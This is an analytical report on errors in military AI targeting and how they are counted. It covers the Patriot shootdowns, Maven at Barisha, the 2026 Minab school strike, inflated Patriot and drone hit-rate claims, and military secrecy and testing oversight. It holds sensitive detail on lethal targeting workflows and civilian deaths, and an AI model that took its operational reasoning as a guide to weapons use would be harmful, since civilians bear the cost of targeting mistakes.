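In two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software itself misidentified the aircraft. On 23 March, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought the battery was under attack. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down the US Navy jet in CNA's example, killing the pilot, after the software had classed it as a ballistic missile.

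British investigators found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. They also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery was missing some of its own communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The machine misclassified the aircraft, but the Army's training encouraged the crew to fire before the software could correct the error.

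In the second case, it is even less clear who decided to fire. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once. If so, the software misclassified the jet, and the officer gave an order without realising what it would do.

Patriot's mistakes also have to be judged against the volume of friendly traffic, because even a low error rate could make a large share of its missile reports false. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the campaign and nine Iraqi missiles engaged by Patriots. If the software had wrongly classed just one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been friendly aircraft. People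 chose to let crews fire on such reports within a minute, in a sky full of their own aircraft.

### A correct detection at Barisha

During the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, the only thing it is known to have done there. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that people might have missed the vehicle because most American surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The ground commander then had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat.

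If Barakat is right that he and his friends were farm workers on their way home, the commander made the error, not the software. Yet the men might well have got home if Maven had missed them. Better detection gives commanders more objects to judge, and some of those judgments will be wrong. Suppose a commander wrongly attacks one in every 50 civilian vehicles he notices near a raid. If new software raises the number he notices from 50 to 100, he will attack two instead of one, though neither he nor the software has become less accurate. The software would also give him earlier warning of vehicles carrying fighters, so the extra detections may still be worth having.

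Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. Before then, anyone who believed Barakat over the US military would have classified the incident as a purely human mistake.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Much more information is available about the strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land once inside the base. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed painted walls and a football pitch.

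The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the targeting, in a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, MIDB, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

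The age of the pictures is harder to interpret. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. But those would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Perhaps the images were older than reported or too coarse, in which case the failure was not getting new ones. Or perhaps the school grounds were visible and somebody misread them. Better image analysis, by a person or a machine, would have helped only in the second case.

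In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise the targets. Planners fed the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven did in minutes much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

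*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites American officials who said the attacks on Iran began at 9.45am local time. The provincial governor said a missile hit the school at 10.45. According to the Airwars incident record (2026), a teacher who survived said it hit at about 11.16 and a second missile followed less than a minute later. Staff had already begun sending the children home, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect them. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. The school was one of several buildings hit, and the planners may have been right about some of the others.

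The reported death tolls differ slightly. Early Iranian reports gave 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered this to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet relays Iranian state television, still gave 168 on 22 November.

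### Nine months without a public finding

Investigators still disagree about why the school was hit, or at least have not made their evidence public. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 March that an initial military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

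In October officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, though other officials called it all but complete. A House bill would require the department to send the report to Congress within 30 days of completion. In November Iran announced legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, which might eventually lead to the release of more documents.

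A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that this was a war crime, because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that, according to the mission, the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. Bloomberg's officials do not mention this.

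Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander would have seemed more credible at a site listed as an IRGC facility. But they point to different mistakes. If the old label was the whole reason for the strike, correcting the database would probably have prevented it. If planners were targeting a commander, they would also have needed to check the tip, and a corrected label would have helped only if they took the correction seriously.

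### What Maven contributed

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time, but Manson says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the strikes were not exclusively due to AI. The Minab site had been in the database for years before anybody used Claude, so in this case "generating" a target may have meant little more than moving an old entry up a list.

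*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the published evidence doesn't establish that AI decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people made the final decision on every target. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

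Palantir has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may be right on the narrow question, since Maven seems to have passed on what the military had put into it. The officials criticize how people used the software. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why. The misunderstanding was human, but it could not have happened without the software. Kane and Chaudhry warn more generally of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, because language models produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. A mislabeled entry looks just as tidy on screen as a correct one.

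The pace made careful checking harder. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. On his figures, the earlier planners spent roughly 6 to 13 working days of staff time on each target, while the person in 2026, working 12 hours a day without a break, had five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his product, and other people presumably reviewed the targets afterwards. But five minutes is too short to commission a new photograph, look for an old colleague's note and call an analyst.

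Accurate recognition would not have solved this. A perfect building detector would have correctly detected a two-storey building at those coordinates. The planners needed to know how people used the building, and for that they relied on a database that was years out of date.

Slow planning by people has produced the same kind of error. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners misjudged the location of a Yugoslav military agency and no database showed the embassy at its new address. Retired General Jack Shanahan, who used to run Project Maven, also holds people responsible for Minab. He told the Los Angeles Times, according to The Decoder, that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional step for this, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.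 Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September thought human approval might not be a sufficient safeguard.

### Could software have caught the mistake?

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab, that the military had too little automation for checking targets. The school had its own website and had been online for years. Software could have compared every proposed target with public maps and websites, found a school where the database listed an IRGC facility, and sent the case to a person. It could also have searched for notes like the one from 2019. A model that can recognise ports and airports in satellite photographs might well detect a playground in a recent one.

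This is a strong argument because the check wouldn't need to be very accurate. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and the check flags four of them along with 10% of the other 995. Analysts would receive about 104 warnings. At half an hour each, ten analysts could review them all in a little over five hours. The review would be worth that time even if only one of the four correct warnings concerned a school.

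After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many the function missed or how often its warnings were false. Such a function wouldn't catch everything, because some schools have no website, maps go out of date, and an enemy could protect a barracks by listing it as a school. Staff may also check less carefully once they know that software is checking. Roughly the same thing happened at Central Command, even though the software was doing no checking at the time.

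The simplest remedy was to let the analyst's system send notes to the target database, which required no AI. Someone would then have had seven years to read a note sent in 2019.

### Counting the same four cases differently

A researcher who wanted an error rate for machines would need a rule for sorting such cases. Here are three possible tests, taking the Tornado as the Patriot case and assuming that Barakat and his friends were civilians:

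| | Was the software's output false? | Did the strike depend on that output? | Could people have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Patriot | Yes | Yes | Yes, within about a minute |
| Barisha | No | Probably | Yes |
| Minab | Yes, but copied from the database | Unclear | Yes |

By the first test, the machine was at fault in two of the four cases, or in one if repeating a human error doesn't count as a fault. By the second, it was at fault in at least one and possibly all four. By the third, all four were human errors. The third test will nearly always give that result where a person has to approve the attack, however bad the software is, so an armed force that used this test could truthfully report almost no machine errors.

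None of these tests is obviously wrong. A developer who wants to fix a classifier needs the first, while a court may care most about the third. To decide whether to use the software at all, it would be more useful to compare the mistakes of whole teams with and without it, because that doesn't require dividing the blame for each strike. Mistakes that staff make by wrongly trusting the software would count against it, and so would a correct detection that leads a commander to attack farm workers.

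## How far can figures from manufacturers and armed forces be relied on?

Most public figures on how well weapons find or hit their targets come from the companies that make them or the armed forces that use them. These organisations know the systems best, but they also benefit when the figures are high. Outsiders can rarely check the figures against what happened in combat. One of the best-documented attempts to do so concerns the Patriot air defence missile in 1991, partly because television crews filmed it in use.

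### Patriot against the Scuds

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and crews tried to shoot them down with American-made Patriot missiles. On 15 February, President Bush visited the Raytheon plant that built the Patriot and announced that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The Army lowered its figure from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review of the dispute for a panel of the American Physical Society, explains that the 59% was a share of about 44 Scuds, of which the Army counted 22 as destroyed and another four as deflected or weakened.

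The early figures relied on a misleading signal. A Patriot explodes near its target, not on contact, and its computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever the missile went off where it expected the Scud to be. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that the fuse could detonate at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. The Scuds also often broke up on the way down, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets. Several times, crews reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

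After the war, the Army had few records to work from. Most Patriot units did not run recording devices, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. Its analysts therefore treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. But some units never looked for damage, and one engineer did the main survey in Saudi Arabia, reaching the sites days or weeks later and covering about a third of the engagements.

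Counting a warhead as destroyed because no damage was found can greatly inflate the success rate. Suppose Patriots destroy 10 of 40 warheads, and searchers find the damage from only half of the other 30. The record will show 25 successes, or 63%, when the true rate is 25%.

The House committee also noticed that some Scuds had broken up and landed as duds although no Patriot had engaged them. If a Patriot had been fired at one of these, the Army would have cited the dud as evidence of a successful interception.

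The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, examined the roughly 25% of engagements in which the Army was most confident that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of this, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9% of all engagements, or roughly four Scuds. The Patriot's actual success rate could be higher, because a destroyed warhead may leave no evidence that anyone finds.

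### What the television footage showed

George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two researchers at MIT, used news footage to measure how far the Patriots had missed by. The method in Lewis and Postol (1993), *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, is simple enough to follow. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud travelling at 2 kilometres a second moves about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol took the first frame that showed a Patriot's fireball and measured the gap on the screen between the fireball and the Scud. They divided this by the distance the Scud appeared to move from one frame to the next, which gives a number N. The explosion could have happened up to one frame earlier, so

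true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × apparent distance the Scud moves per frame

A miss counted as clear only if N was at least 3. For a Scud seen from the side and moving 70 metres per frame, that means a miss of at least 140 metres, well beyond the range of about 5 to 10 metres at which a Patriot's fragments were lethal.

Of the 32 interception attempts they could measure, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next, such as whether a bright flash appeared when the falling object reached the ground. When they included some less complete footage, they scored 28 of 29 engagements as failures and found no destroyed warheads. The Army counted only 18 failures in the entire war, so the two counts contradict each other even if every unfilmed engagement was a success.

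An Army-commissioned study concluded that the videos were useless for this purpose, and experts whom GAO (1992) consulted also called them unreliable. Sullivan and colleagues disagree, arguing that the method allows for the crude footage by counting only misses too large for the blur to explain. However, they did not remeasure the tapes, and one of the six doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead.

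Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) defended the Patriot in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, and the journal published the reply without full peer review. They accept eight of the failures, because those Scuds did heavy damage on the ground. But they object that 17 others were judged failures on weak evidence, such as a flash on impact or a bright dot that kept falling. A fast-moving object can produce a flash without exploding, and a falling dot doesn't show that the warhead still worked. They say that by these standards a Patriot could hardly be counted as successful unless it made the Scud disintegrate. The last four were judged failures from the miss distances alone, and in two of those cases they report that searchers recovered Scud debris with Patriot damage.

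If searchers matched that debris to the right Scuds, it is good evidence against the claim that Patriots destroyed nothing. But it doesn't establish the 59% figure, because an engagement whose reported failure is doubtful has an unknown result and can't be counted as a success. The Army's later figures also imply about six successes in Israel, while Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said there was one at most.

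Officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices scored the engagements with help from Raytheon, which the Army paid $520,000 for its analysis. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge its performance in war. Stein and colleagues write that they agree almost completely with the panel's general lessons, even though they worked mostly for the manufacturer. The same worry applies to Lavender, because the Israeli army's own staff checked it.

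Patriot was one of several weapons with inflated figures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about other weapons in that war, including the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### Hit rates for guided drones in Ukraine

The most quoted recent figure comes from CSIS, which reported in 2025 that automatic guidance had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, then marks the target on the screen. Software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

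The figures come from interviews. CSIS writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but it doesn't give the number of flights, the dates or a list of units. Yaroslav Azhnyuk reported a similar rise for one brigade, from 20% to 80%, but this may not be separate confirmation because CSIS interviewed him too. CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That is nearly the same claim, since at a 12% hit rate it takes about eight drones on average to get one hit.

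The size of the improvement depends heavily on the pilots in the comparison. CSIS's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manual drones in general. A rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold, but a rise from 40% to 75%, though valuable, would be less than a doubling.

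The claim can grow further when others repeat it. Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that a million guided drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". CSIS counted nearly two million drones built in Ukraine in 2024, so a million would be about half. If half the drones hit four times as often and the total stayed the same, there would be 2.5 times as many hits.

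Other sources are more mixed. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* listed final guidance and target locking among the specific, predictable tasks that suit limited machine learning. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says the drones can't hit moving trucks yet, whereas CSIS says the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h. The two may be describing different drones. Matviyuk's remark about camouflaged targets, which Livingstone quotes, is about a step before the final approach.

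Guidance very probably helps, but how much it helps on average is much less certain. Russian jammers often protect only the last 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and software that needs no radio link can guide a drone across that distance. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that one pilot said he could not have hit his target 20 kilometres away without it.

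Reuters describes that target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank". The guidance software could not have determined whether it was one, because it follows whatever the pilot has marked. A hit rate of 75% is therefore compatible with any rate of misidentification. Better guidance can also mean that more wrong vehicles are hit, even if pilots are no worse at identifying targets. Suppose pilots choose the wrong vehicle in 10 of every 100 attacks. They would hit one or two of those ten vehicles at a hit rate of 15%, and seven or eight at 75%. If they would have kept sending drones until one hit, however, all ten vehicles would have been hit anyway, and better guidance would mean fewer stray drones crashing nearby.

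A reported hit may not mean that the target was destroyed. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", which will usually damage a tank but may not destroy it.

### Three companies' claims

CSIS also reports several companies' claims about their products. ZIR is a kit that finds and tracks targets for strike drones, Griselda sorts intercepted calls and messages for useful intelligence, and V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI.

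| | ZIR | Griselda | V-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Precision of about 90 cm, from up to 1 km away | 99% less human labour | Flew through heavy jamming and found a missile battery |
| What it measures | Closeness to the aim point | Staff time | Whether the mission succeeded |
| Test described | None for the 90 cm | None | One range trial, one mission |
| Compared with | Nothing | Manual processing | Nothing |
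| Outside check | None described | None described | Ukrainian forces took part |

None of these claims includes a rate of correct identification. ZIR is the most relevant case, because its software sorts objects into types that include infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. It would be very useful to know how often the software labels a civilian car as a military vehicle, but the 90-centimetre figure describes only where the drone lands. The company trained the software on open-source data, and CSIS doesn't report whether the company tested it on different images.

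The 99% figure for Griselda is the company founder's estimate of the labour saved, and it could be accurate even if the software misunderstood a tenth of the conversations. To find out whether the software also improves intelligence, someone would have to give the same recordings to experienced analysts and compare their mistakes with the software's.

The evidence for V-BAT is the strongest. It passed a trial against seven jammers, then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back coordinates that Ukrainian forces used for a successful rocket strike. However, Shield AI's engineers were there to help, and one successful mission doesn't establish a high success rate, since a drone that fails half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single test.

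### How honest figures come out too high

A company can produce an inflated figure without lying, for instance by testing its product on clear days, when trials are easier to arrange and film. If a drone hits 85% of its targets in clear weather and 35% in fog, and 40% of days are foggy, its average is 65%. A company that advertises the 85% is reporting its trial accurately but overstating how well the drone would perform in war.

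Leaving out failed runs can matter even more. In a hypothetical example, a brigade launches 100 guided drones. Jamming brings down 25 on the way, 15 find no target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The hit rate is 75% for drones that locked on to a target, but 45% for all drones launched. The company may reasonably argue that the rate should exclude drones that crashed before anyone switched on its software, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the lower figure.

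Developers can also tune a system to its test without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its software on the same 100 images and keeps the one that scores highest. If every version is really 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, chance alone will lift the best score to about 87%. On new images, that version will fall back to about 80%. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but developers who fix the test mistakes one by one can improve the test score far more than they improve accuracy on other images. The Pentagon's prediction of how a DASH-2 planning tool would score after one adjustment carries this risk.

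Finally, good results are more likely to reach the public. Suppose ten brigades each make 20 attacks with a drone whose true hit rate is 50%. By luck, the best brigade will typically score 13 or 14 hits (65–70%), and a salesman is likely to cite that result. CSIS warns that footage of successful strikes is also unrepresentative, since most missions with small, cheap drones fail.

Figures are more credible when they go against the interest of the people who release them. The Army's numbers for Maven are an example, because they show the software performing worse than Army analysts.

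### Buyers and soldiers as a check

Armed forces that depend on a weapon have strong reasons to find out whether it works. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of Shield AI's drones only after the jamming trial and the mission near the front. Soldiers also drop tools that fail, as the special operations troops in Somalia did with the first version of Maven. In 2022, Russian jamming defeated the older X2 drone made by Skydio, an American company, and damaged the company's reputation among Ukrainian troops. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years and built a new model that could change frequencies. Skydio has now shipped about 1,000 drones there.

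How soldiers use a system can be better evidence of its performance than its maker's claims. Ukraine uses a network of acoustic sensors called Zvook to listen for incoming drones and missiles, and keeps many of its radars off until the network raises an alert. Commanders would be unlikely to take that risk if they had seen the network miss many attacks.

Users can check a manufacturer's figures only when they can see the failures. The Patriot crews in 1991 had good reason to care whether their missiles worked, but their screens indicated that they were succeeding. A drone pilot who misses a tank usually knows within seconds and can complain to the manufacturer. If he hits a farmer's truck that he mistook for an army truck, he will probably report a success, and the manufacturer can count it in the hit rate.

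## What does secrecy keep outsiders from checking?

Journalists and foreign governments usually can't find out how often a drone's software mistakes a bus for a tank, because armed forces keep most of the evidence secret. Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders dependent on whoever checks the software inside the military.

Armed forces commonly withhold five kinds of information:

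| Withheld | What outsiders can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Target signatures and training images | Whether the software learned the vehicle or a shortcut, and whether it ever saw civilian vehicles |
| Test reports | Which weather, terrain and disguises the testers tried |
| Error rates | What share of the software's reports would be right where targets are rare |
| Rules for acting on a detection | The confidence threshold, who checks a report and how long they have |
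| Whether a given strike used AI | Whether strikes with AI hit the wrong people more or less often than other strikes |

A signature is the pattern that an object produces on a sensor, such as the bright points in its radar echo. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, told a House of Lords committee that the few military datasets are private to the forces that collected them. In the same hearing, which the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records, the researcher Taniel Yusef pointed out that people choose the labels and thresholds, so one team's 80% accuracy may not mean the same as another's. A published error rate would therefore be hard to interpret without the labelling rules. (Both women campaign for limits on autonomous weapons.)

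Officials sometimes outline the rules for acting on a detection. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024) that Maven helped find potential targets but not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. She also said that in exercises, an AI tool "frequently fell short" of people in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. That admission makes her account more credible, but outsiders would still need to know how long the checks took and how often they led to a rejection.

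### Did AI help choose this target?

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month, Moore said machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). The military eventually acknowledged killing one civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

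For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described.

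Both statements could be true if the investigation never looked into AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target. "No indication" in such a file is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI. Moore's figure matches the number of targets attacked that night, so if she was speaking precisely, the software helped with nearly all of them and very probably with this one. She may instead have meant that it helped with the operation in general.

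It is unclear whether the military kept no record of which strikes used AI, failed to consult one or preferred not to say. If it kept no record, the problem is worse than secrecy, because even an official with every clearance couldn't compare the strikes that used AI with those that didn't, and declassifying files decades later wouldn't make the comparison possible.

### Questions from Congress

The strike on the school in Minab led members of Congress to ask about Maven. On 11 March 2026, more than 40 senators sent a letter asking for a copy of any procedures that service members use to verify AI-generated targets, and set a deadline of 18 March (Office of Senator Peters, 2026). The next day, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than 100 House colleagues asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. They requested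 an answer by 20 March.

A Pentagon official told NBC News that the strike was under investigation and that the department would "respond directly to the authors", according to NBC News Clone's *Democrats ask Pentagon about Iran school strike and role of AI* (2026), an adapted copy of the network's story. A direct reply could be private or classified, so the lack of a public one doesn't prove that nobody answered. But Livingstone reported on 24 March that lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation. In November Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who had signed the Senate letter, said there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, "but I need to know that for a fact", according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* by the Iranian agency Mehr News. Her remark seems at odds with Central Command's own statement in March that its forces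 were using AI tools in the war.

Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, so they could check what the public can't, but some haven't tried very hard. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he didn't have a detailed enough view to know whether a person always approves the strikes, and that he wasn't seeking one because he was too busy. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

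Three senior Democratic senators later asked for investigations into Minab and into an aborted military operation for which AI had allegedly supplied false intelligence, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wanted inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, to have unrestricted access, and they asked for more public disclosure of the findings.

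### The checks inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires developers to show through realistic tests that a weapon works as expected, including against an enemy who adapts, and to retest it after changing it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some types are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but not the separate legal review.

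Maven would not normally need the senior officials' approval, because it proposes targets to people and isn't itself a weapon. The directive also doesn't require anyone to publish the test results. Nor does it require anyone to compare the weapon with a soldier doing the same job, so a weapon could pass every test and still identify targets less accurately than people do.

These rules may also have become easier to set aside. Kane and Chaudhry report that in January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. The board may therefore be able to waive the tests required by Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not law. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance (work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

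The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, has a firmer legal basis. It oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and is independent of the programmes that develop them. In May 2025 it had 94 staff. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that the office had redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery.

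Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises GAO's later review of the effects. The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops, but it reported no confirmed case of this. The count also covers weapons of every kind, not just those that use AI.

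GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that automatically identify targets. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after troops began using it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps projects follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) adds that a council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage. But an armed force that doesn't monitor a system in use won't learn its error rate in war, so it will have no such figure to publish or keep secret.

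### Legal reviews, and Britain's practice

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". It does not require them to publish their conclusions, and they rarely do. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

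Britain, unlike the United States, has a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Military lawyers at its Ministry of Defence do this, and the ministry has published an account of how they work, but it doesn't normally release the reviews. So in both countries, outsiders can generally learn how weapons are reviewed but not what the reviews concluded.

British policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the government had made a good start and that the phrase was worth developing. Yusef objected that the phrase leaves open who decides what is appropriate, how to measure it and who can see the result.

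Publishing the legal reviews would be of limited help. The lawyers assess whether a force can use a weapon lawfully, and a weapon can pass that test while making more mistakes than a soldier. The lawyers also depend on the testers' data. Yusef warned that a weapon that updates itself in the field is, past a certain point, no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. The same could happen with software that developers update as often as they updated Maven in Ukraine.

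### What secrecy protects

Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to learn which disguises the software misses. With a detailed test report, the enemy could learn this without capturing and testing a system.

The Pentagon used a broader version of this argument in 2026, when its test office moved its annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card. An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is plausible, since AI can search and combine thousands of pages that few analysts would have had time to read. But the law requires the office to publish the reports it sends to Congress. Past reports had also been public for years, so any serious adversary probably has copies, and withholding future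 reports would protect more than restricting old ones.

Cleared testers may also know much more than outsiders. They can use the actual sensors and radar images of real foreign tanks, while academics mostly depend on public benchmarks. If cleared testers concluded that a system outperformed analysts, their evidence could be better than anything in the public literature.

However, the case for secrecy is much stronger for some figures than for others. An enemy would gain a lot from learning which disguises work. It would gain less from learning how often the software mistakes an ordinary bus for a launcher, though that could still help an enemy that wanted civilians to be hit. This error rate is the figure that matters most to the civilians at risk. The military has sometimes judged that releasing error rates was safe. Army and Air Force officers have publicly described poor scores for Maven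 and for an experimental program.

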